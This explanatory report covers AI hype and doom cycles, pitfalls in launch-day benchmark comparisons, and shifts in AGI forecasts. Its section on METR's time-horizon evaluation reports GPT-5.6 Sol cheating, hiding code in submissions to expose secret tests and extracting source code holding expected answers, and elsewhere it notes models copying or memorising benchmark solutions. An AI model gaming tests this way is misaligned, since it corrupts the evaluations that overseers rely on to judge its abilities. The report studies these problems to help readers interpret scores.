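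The preference for vivid stories is much older than social media. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public discussion of automation. Programmable logic controllers, the plain boxes that run factory machinery, arguably had a greater effect and got far less attention.

The evidence for social feeds is weaker. Shumer's essay and Coxon's resignation post were both frightening and both spread widely, but people noticed them because they spread. A test of whether frightening or thrilling claims spread further than others would need to sample all posts about a release, including those nobody shared, and adjust for each author's follower count.

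If editors and users always prefer extremes, hype and doom should make up a similar share of coverage every month, so that preference doesn't by itself explain the swings. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that attention rises and falls because Americans rarely stay focused on a domestic problem for long, however important it is. A problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays prominent for a short time and gradually fades from view, largely unsolved. Downs called this the issue-attention cycle and attributed it to both the nature of certain problems and the way the media interact with the public.

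One of Downs's stages combines alarm about a problem with euphoria about society's ability to solve it, so it only partly matches the mix of doom and hype about AI. People then discover how much a solution would cost, grow discouraged or bored, and turn to something newer. The pause letter and the calls for regulation that followed it fit this pattern better than the excitement over GPT-4 does.

Downs based the cycle on his impressions of environmental policy rather than on measurements. Later counts of changes to American federal agencies showed cycles in many policy areas. Their timing differed between areas, but activity was usually highest during or just after the peak of public concern. Critics have objected that the theory has too many stages and neglects how attention can last.

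Attention to AI has lasted, as the growing number of AI posts on Hacker News shows. Downs thought people lose interest in a problem partly because it stops being exciting, but AI companies keep supplying new material. His cycle may therefore describe how attention moves from one aspect of AI to another, such as cheating in schools, lost jobs or extinction, better than it describes interest in AI as a whole.

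### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that turns a company's boasts into warnings. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the idea to a joke by the writer Cory Doctorow about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps trying to sell to investors. Meta benefits if investors believe that its technology is exceptionally good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds accepts that claim and objects only to how the company uses its power.

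Vinsel's argument explains why hype and doom about AI rise together. A company says its models will soon transform the world. Critics accept this and warn that the transformation will be terrible. The public hears that AI is enormously powerful from two groups that seem to be opponents, which makes each group more believable. This encourages investors and draws attention away from ordinary harms. In Morris's terms, the critics reverse the valence of the claim but don't dispute the technology's effectiveness or trajectory. By 2023 commentators were applying the argument to talk of extinction, as in the Vice podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

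Bareis similarly complains that the warnings of 2023 pushed aside questions about misinformation and about the few companies that own the models, the data and the infrastructure. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel made a related objection in 2024, that critical researchers tend to study the latest hyped technologies, which few people use yet, instead of things already doing harm. That objection has less force against AI research now that so many people use AI.

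Others have turned the accusation on people inside the companies. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a group that campaigns against AI's harms, Jones (2026) defines criti-hype as exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power, and gives Coxon and Hubinger as examples. He complains that neither gave evidence for his prediction, and that journalists repeated Hubinger's 10% without asking for any. He suspects that such warnings can help a company ahead of a stock-market listing, or lead to regulation that its smaller rivals can't afford. Yet he also calls the existential threat "very real" and mentions AI that builds biological weapons or attacks critical infrastructure. He therefore objects less to the idea that AI could be catastrophic than to the size and vagueness of the predictions and the people who make them.

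The accusation fits some warnings better than others. A chief executive who calls his own product dangerously powerful may gain publicity and investment, while a researcher who resigns to give a warning, as Hinton did, loses at least a salary. Anthropic also gave up sales, at least for a while, when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. A sceptic can answer that exclusivity is good advertising. This is hard to rule out in a single case, but it becomes less plausible the longer a company holds back a finished model that customers would pay for.

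Most people who issued warnings in 2023 gave up little by doing so. As Bareis points out, none of the companies stopped training models after the pause letter. But the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction, helped to draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. The big technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. If talk of catastrophe were simply a way to win regulation that suits large companies, they should have welcomed such a bill, though they may still have liked the publicity from the warnings.

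A claim can serve somebody's interests and still be true. A roofer earns money when he finds leaks, and some roofs do leak, but his interest makes his word weaker evidence. Suppose he says "you need a new roof" to 90% of customers who need one and to 80% of those who don't. A customer who thought there was a 50% chance of needing a new roof should move to about 53% after hearing him. She shouldn't go below 50%, because his interest in the sale doesn't make her roof any sounder. Anyone who treats a company's warning as evidence that its technology is weak makes this mistake.

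A warning that goes against the speaker's interests is better evidence that he believes it, but sincere people can be wrong. New Lines Magazine wrote that Musk kept his name in the press by warning of an AI apocalypse, but might also mean it. It added that the community where many of these ideas began had spent years obsessing over one subject, which was a reason for scepticism but didn't make the community wrong. Checking the claim itself can settle such doubts. Dozens of volunteers checked the Riemann proof, so people can now judge it without relying on their opinion of Anthropic. Nobody can check a probability of extinction this way, so the speaker's motives and judgement will always matter more for P(doom).

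### News that arrives in lumps

The least cynical explanation is that commentary swings in response to important developments, which arrive unevenly. Steady improvement can produce sudden changes in what people can do with a model. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. A gain of nine percentage points per step has made the model useful for a job it used to fail most of the time.

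A more powerful model gives both hopeful and fearful people more reason to feel as they do, so real advances can also explain why hype and doom rise together. The best example is the Riemann proof, which caused both excitement and alarm.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, however. The stir over Claude Code came long after its release, though improvements to the tool in the meantime may explain some of the delay. Shumer's essay also spread widely even though Read found almost nothing new in it. At such moments, people seem to be reacting to one another as much as to anything new.

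The explanations are hard to tell apart when a big advance comes with a big promotional campaign, because nearly all of them then predict a strong reaction. They disagree more when the two come separately:

| Explanation | Large advance, little promotion | Small advance, heavy promotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectations | shock | disappointment |
| Promises | little reaction | excitement at first, then pressure on the company |
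| Selection by media and feeds | depends on how vivid the story is | depends on how vivid the story is |
| Criti-hype | little doom, as there is no boast to repeat | hype and doom |
| Real news | strong reaction | little reaction |

Alpöge's proof belongs in the middle column. It drew an enormous reaction without any promotion, which counts against the idea that companies have to manufacture the excitement. But media selection would also predict that reaction, because the Riemann Hypothesis was already famous, and so would expectations, because few people had thought a proof was close.

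Blind trials could separate real news from the other explanations. Before each launch, researchers would have the same group of users try the new model and its predecessor on their own work, without telling them which was which. The users then couldn't react to the model's reputation, its maker's promises or other people's posts. If they notice large gains in the releases that set off hype and doom, and small gains in those that people ignore, the swings reflect real news. If the gains they notice are about the same size for every release, the swings have another cause.

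Tracking opinion for some months after a release would also help. A model that could do a job in February can still do it in June, so a reaction to real news should mostly last. If excitement regularly fades without new evidence against the model, that would suggest it came from expectations, promotion or the media.

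## What does a launch-day benchmark comparison show?

Without blind trials, readers on launch day mostly have to judge a new model by its benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. The company releasing the model usually publishes the scores itself, in a table with its own model in the first column. These tables are informative, but readers can easily misjudge how large a gain they show.

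### Who makes the table

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has 40 rows of scores. OpenAI chose the tests, and at least nine rows come from tests it describes as internal, which outsiders presumably can't repeat. It also chose the models to compare against: its previous model (GPT-5.6 Sol), three Claude models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google's lighter range.

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, has a score in only 17 of the 40 rows. In the other rows, a top score for Astra doesn't show that it beat its newest competitor. Some scores may be missing for legitimate reasons. For example, OpenAI explains in a footnote that the Fable models refuse most of the questions in three biology and chemistry tests.

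Astra beats Fable 5.1 in 15 of the 17 rows with scores for both. Fable 5.1 wins on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and on the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these results. But it introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model, even though all three Claude models scored higher on the Intelligence Index. It also called Astra the best model for software engineering, although a Claude model was slightly ahead in three of the six coding rows.

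Comparisons also depend on the models' settings. Users can adjust a model's reasoning effort, which is roughly how much processing it does before answering, and OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort. This favours models tested at many settings. Suppose a model is equally good at six settings, and chance variation in each result has a standard deviation of two points. The best of the six results will on average be about 2.5 points too high, while a rival's single published score will have no such upward bias.

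Some gaps partly reflect how the test was run. On a new test of turning recent software vulnerabilities into working attacks, the table lists Astra at 39.0% and Sol at 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a limit on the number of turns held Sol back, and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. That score reduces the difference to a little over threefold, but anyone who copies the table without the footnotes will report the sevenfold figure.

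### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The harness is the software around a model during a test, such as its tools and memory, and it can change a score far more than effort does. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking games whose rules and goals the model has to work out by playing. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people, so 50% doesn't mean that it solved half the games. People can solve all of them, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public ones.

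GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The score puzzled OpenAI, which reported what it found in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

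When Astra came out, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested it with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning and used compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
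| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 99.9% with a full memory and no reasoning effort, but 62.7% with maximum effort and only its own notes. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure because every company's models use the same minimal interface. The 99.9% result measures how well Astra does with the memory features that OpenAI built for it, and may matter more to customers who use those features.

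OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness, but not that Sol had used the standard one. The comparison spread widely, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the site's launch coverage had repeated it. When both models use the standard harness, the gap falls from 92 points to 55, which is still very large.

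### Broken tasks and remembered answers

A fair harness doesn't make up for faulty tasks. Until early 2026, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of coding ability. Its 500 problems come from issues that programmers had already reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the original report and the unfixed code, and its fix counts as correct if it passes tests the model can't see.

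*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In one case the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't name, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

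There are about 82 of those flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and part of this apparent slowdown may have occurred because few solvable problems were left.

Leaks, by contrast, raise scores. Because the projects are public, the problems and their fixes can end up in a model's training data. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced details of some problems or their original fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini reproduced the fix with its exact line numbers. A model could therefore score higher because it was better at programming or because it had memorized more answers.

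OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's second audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had overly strict tests, and others had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

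If that estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. A model at 80% must have passed about a third or more of the broken tasks, through lax tests, lucky guesses or memorized answers. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Broken tasks can account for at most 30 of the 57 points gained. The rest came from sound tasks, though leaked answers could have helped with those too.

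### FrontierMath before and after its repair

FrontierMath avoids some of these leaks because Epoch AI, which runs it, keeps most of the problems private. Its hardest set, Tier 4, contains research-level mathematics. But Epoch has changed the test several times, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch let models use ten times as much text per problem in November 2025 and corrected scores on two faulty Tier 4 problems in January 2026. In May, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. Epoch released a new version in June, after correcting 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removing seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

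In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 38% on the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, and in June Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version. Some of that 50-point gain came from the corrections, which raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A sounder comparison is between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which scored about 75% on the corrected version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported the gap between them.

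Tier 4 is also small. Two of its 43 problems are public and Epoch scores models on the other 41, so each problem is worth 2.4 points. Astra's 97.6% means 40 correct answers and Fable 5.1's 87.8% means 36, so the gap of almost ten points comes from four problems.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of it, which might have given its models an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checks for this using the old Tier 4, where OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld, the opposite of what a leak would produce. With so few problems, the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the check could miss a modest advantage.

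Composite scores change in the same way. OpenAI's launch table gives Astra 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, while Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* later listed it at 57. Artificial Analysis revises its index, so the lower score doesn't mean the model got worse.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even an unchanged test can leave a model's ability very uncertain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, and eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns readers not to confuse the time horizon with how long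 the model can keep running.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what to do with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
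| --- | --- | --- |
| count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The usual rule of counting tricks as failures makes sense for a customer, who wants a working program. It may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting the tricks as successes is clearly too generous. Leaving them out gives METR no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

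METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. The first would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, while the last would mean Sol could do jobs that take a person nearly seven weeks. Even the interval under the usual rule spans a factor of eight, or three doublings, which would be a year of progress if time horizons doubled every four months.

METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based partly on scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable, but a conclusion that relies on the trend can't also be evidence that the trend has continued.

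### Records that the trend predicts

Even a perfectly accurate score measures only how good a model is. To tell whether the score is surprising, a forecaster needs an expected score to compare it with.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

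On these figures, the index should rise by roughly two points (15 × 7/52) in seven weeks. If nothing unusual is happening, a new model should therefore set a record by about two points around seven times a year, and companies and reporters will describe it as a record each time.

Epoch AI's published index values show that GPT-5.2 Pro led at the start of 2026 and that four models then took the lead in turn during the first half of the year. The expected gains assume a rate of 15 points a year.

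| New leader in 2026 | Days since previous leader | Expected gain | Actual gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) | 56 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March) | 28 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April) | 49 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | 47 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

All four were records, and two of them were slightly disappointing. The gains add up to 7.4 points in 180 days, which is almost exactly 15 a year. Each model missed its expected gain by only about one point, while Epoch's 90% intervals reach about three points either side of a recent model's score. (Errors in two models' scores may partly cancel, because many of the benchmarks are the same, so the gap between them could be more certain than either score.)

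Someone who had already built the trend into their AGI timeline would have had little reason to change it after any of these releases, though they might have become a bit more confident that the trend would hold. Someone who had expected progress to stall would have had more reason to revise their timeline.

Forecasters need to know whether a new model's result fits the existing trend, and evaluators sometimes report this. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and described it as on-trend.

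### Releases that beat the trend

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 may well have been a real surprise. OpenAI's score with the Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in the eight weeks between the releases of Sol and Astra, and ARC Prize called the new model a noticeable "step-function change". With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, contrary to ARC Prize's supposition before it launched the benchmark that AI would keep needing more actions than people to learn a game.

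One striking row is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the largest of 40 jumps will nearly always be large. The size of a jump also depends on which model it is measured from. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, Astra scored 64.6%, which was 42 points above Sol (22.4%) but 12 points above the previous best, Fable 5.1 (52.6%).

A composite index can hide a large advance in one field because it averages many benchmarks. A model could become much better at cybersecurity, for example, while the index stayed on trend. That advance would still be the important news for somebody worried about cyberattacks.

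Saturated tests, on which the best models score close to full marks, can hide progress entirely. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Astra is less than one point ahead of the much lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where top scores are further from the maximum, Astra scores 57.9% and Flash scores 19.1%. On the current FrontierMath Tier 4, a later model could beat Astra by at most one problem, even if it were much better at mathematics.

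Epoch tries to keep ahead of this by adding harder tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 more benchmarks in July, seven of which feed into the index. It also described MirrorCode, a test in which models work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs. The best model had scored 56%. But adding tests can change a model's index value after the model is released, so anyone checking an old forecast should note which edition of the index it used.

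### What a reader can check on launch day

Most of the useful checks take a few minutes and need no technical skill:

- Write down an expected gain before opening the table. If the last leader on Epoch's index came out ten weeks ago, a new one should be about three points ahead, and only the difference from that is a surprise.
- Read the footnotes to see whether every score in a row comes from the same harness. On the day Astra came out, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that the 99.9% came from OpenAI's custom setup. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, put the lower figure first.
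- Compare the new model with the best rival as well as with its own predecessor, and treat a blank as unknown.
- Convert percentages into numbers of tasks. On a test with 40 tasks, a five-point lead is two tasks.
- Look up the benchmark's version and any known faults, and don't compare scores across versions.
- Find out who ran the test, and on what terms. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says that it didn't change any conclusions after OpenAI's review, but also that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

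Independently reproducing a benchmark score makes it less likely that the score was misreported, but it doesn't fix flaws in the test. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety explains that it reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later estimated that nearly a third of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

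## How have AGI forecasts moved with model releases and other news?

Most forecasters revise their AGI timelines months after a model release and give several reasons at once. The table below shows the main published forecasts since 2022. It includes forecasts from three people who explain their revisions in unusual detail: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project; his colleague Eli Lifland; and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

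The dates are medians. Each row has its own definition of the event, so readers can compare dates within a row but not between rows with different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast, by when it was made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus community | "weakly general AI" | Oct 2022: 2028; Aug 2025: Apr 2027; Nov 2025: Nov 2027; Jul 2026: Aug 2028 |
| Metaculus community | "first general AI system" | Oct 2022: 2040; Aug 2025: Jul 2032; Nov 2025: Jun 2033; Jul 2026: Oct 2032 |
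| AI Impacts survey | machines outperform people at every task | 2022: 2060; 2023: 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | machines can do every occupation | 2022: 2164; 2023: 2116 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | "advanced AI" | Oct 2022: 2060 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | spring 2026: 2050 |
| Greenblatt | AI automates all AI research by the start of 2029 | Jan 2025: 25%; Aug 2025: 15% |
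| Kokotajlo | a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Dec 2025: late 2029; Apr 2026: mid-2028 |
| Lifland | the same | Dec 2025: early 2032; Apr 2026: mid-2030 |
| Lifland | AI can take over AI research | before Nov 2026: about 2030; Nov 2026: 2027 |

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has run two AGI questions since 2020. The easier one is when the public will know of a "weakly general" AI. A single system has to pass a basic Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation. It also has to solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, score in the top quarter on the maths section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The harder question, on the "first general AI system", requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who actively try to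 expose it as a machine, score highly on exams in many subjects and on programming problems, and have enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the median forecast was 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. By July 2026, the median for the easier question was 2028 again, while the median for the harder question was about eight years earlier than it had been in 2022.

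The exams are probably no longer much of an obstacle, so the answer now depends on whether somebody tests one system on both the right kind of Turing test and a video game. A strong new model can make AGI look closer without making anybody more likely to run those tests. This explanation is more likely than forecasters having concluded that nearly four years of frontier models brought AGI no closer.

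Time alone also pushes a median forecast later. If forecasters always give the event a 3% chance of happening in the next month, their median is always about 23 months away, so the median date moves a month later with each month that passes without the event. The median for the easier question has followed roughly this pattern. It was 20 months away in August 2025, 24 months away that November and 25 months away the following July.

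Between November 2025 and July 2026, the median date for the easier question moved nine months later, while the median date for the harder question moved eight months earlier. A journalist who quoted only one of them as "the Metaculus forecast" could have reported that AGI was getting further away or closer, depending on the question. The July readings came too early to show how participants reacted to Astra or to anything that happened in November 2026.

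The longer trend is clearer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models, describes the Metaculus forecasts as falling from 50 years away to five. The five is approximate, since the median for the harder question was still nearly seven years away in August 2025.

### Surveys and panels

The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than those it surveyed in 2022. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys may have contributed to the change, but the wording of the question made a much bigger difference. When the 2023 survey asked about occupations instead of tasks, the median date was 69 years later than for tasks, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues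 explain the gap by saying that the later date requires machines to be deployed in the economy as well as capable. That can't be right, because AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

Publication dates can also mislead. AI Impacts ran its next survey of researchers in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, the month Astra came out. The respondents answered before DeepSeek released R1, so the results can't show how the field reacted to any model released in 2025 or 2026.

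The Forecasting Research Institute accidentally ran something close to a before-and-after test of ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022. The 169 participants in its 2022 tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, and many of them answered a follow-up survey between November and February. The survey repeated only one relevant question, on the chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median hardly changed, from 2.75% to 3%. The AI experts' median fell from 25% to 5%, but five experts answered the first time and 23 the second, so the fall may only reflect who answered.

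The follow-up also showed that answers can vary within one questionnaire, without any news. Superforecasters gave about a 3.8% chance of growth above 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100, even though the longer period includes the shorter one. About 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. Given this much variation, a shift of a few points after a release may mean very little.

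In April and May 2026 the institute surveyed a new expert panel using a demanding definition of AGI, as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 is conditional on that agreement, so an unconditional forecast would be later.

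### Greenblatt after GPT-5

Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) why he had become less confident that AGI would arrive soon. His forecast is for when AI will be able to do all AI research and development without people. In January 2025 he had thought very fast progress was quite plausible, partly because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. At that pace, models could have been completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August.

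Progress in 2025 was fast, but not that fast. METR's time horizon doubled about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024, and several very large training runs produced no great jump. Greenblatt then worked out what would have to happen for full automation by the start of 2029:

- AI would probably need to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. He gave this a chance of about 25%, since it required the time horizon to double every 96 days and he expected 170.
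- AI would then have to automate all of research engineering, which he thought would probably take more than another year.
- Automating the rest of AI research might take a further three to 18 months.

Between January and August, he lowered his probability of automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Nearly all of this change came from his lower confidence in the fastest scenarios. If automation hadn't arrived by the start of 2029, his forecasts implied a 33% chance (25/75) in January, and a 35% chance (30/85) in August, that it would arrive by the start of 2033.

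Although the title names GPT-5, Greenblatt gives no separate figure for its effect. He mentions it as one of the large training runs that brought no great jump. He also thought OpenAI had probably not built it on a much better pretrained model, which suggested that the company expected weak returns from more pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training). Both are reasons to expect longer timelines, but he was comparing his expectations with eight months of progress across the industry, so the ten points can't all be credited to GPT-5.

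Greenblatt moved the other way in 2026 and explained why in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 did significantly better than he had expected. He didn't update much on that alone, because some models will always be fairly large jumps. But Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again, and he had seen AI complete very large programming projects with only moderately sophisticated supporting software.

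### The AI Futures Project moves later, then earlier

Forecasters were moving their AGI dates both earlier and later long before frontier models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The AI Futures Project has switched between earlier and later dates much faster.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". By the end of the year Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. In December the project published a new forecasting model, which gave the later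 dates in the table.

Newspapers reported this as a dramatic retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following the Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. But 2027 was the year in a scenario, and the early 2030s matched Lifland's median forecast, not Kokotajlo's. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead replied that their views had shifted gradually. The project also made Kokotajlo's assumptions the default in its online model to reduce the confusion.

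A few months later both men moved their dates back by about a year and a half. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons:

- METR had revised its time-horizon test, and the new version showed faster growth.
- Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. Together with the revised test, they led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to 4.5.
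- Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace programmers, from three years to one.
- Coding agents had become popular, with Claude Code bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February.
- Some researchers at AI companies whom the forecasters respect kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research.

Kokotajlo's reaction to Opus 4.6 is the clearest case here of a forecaster attributing a specific change to one model. On a simple exponential trend, dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new doubling time, which is roughly a third of his revision. The project's forecasting model is more complicated, and Opus 4.6 also affected his estimate of the trend, but most of the revision still seems to have come from other evidence.

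In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the forecasts had shortened only slightly, though the team was somewhat more confident in them after improving its methods and evidence. Three months later the forecasters changed them far more, mostly because of a study of models available only inside Anthropic.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published the study on 5 November 2026. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks measuring how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. The company gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews, according to the long extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

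The main public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

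The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, which finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate without the newest models was 1.7. Mowshowitz accepts that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

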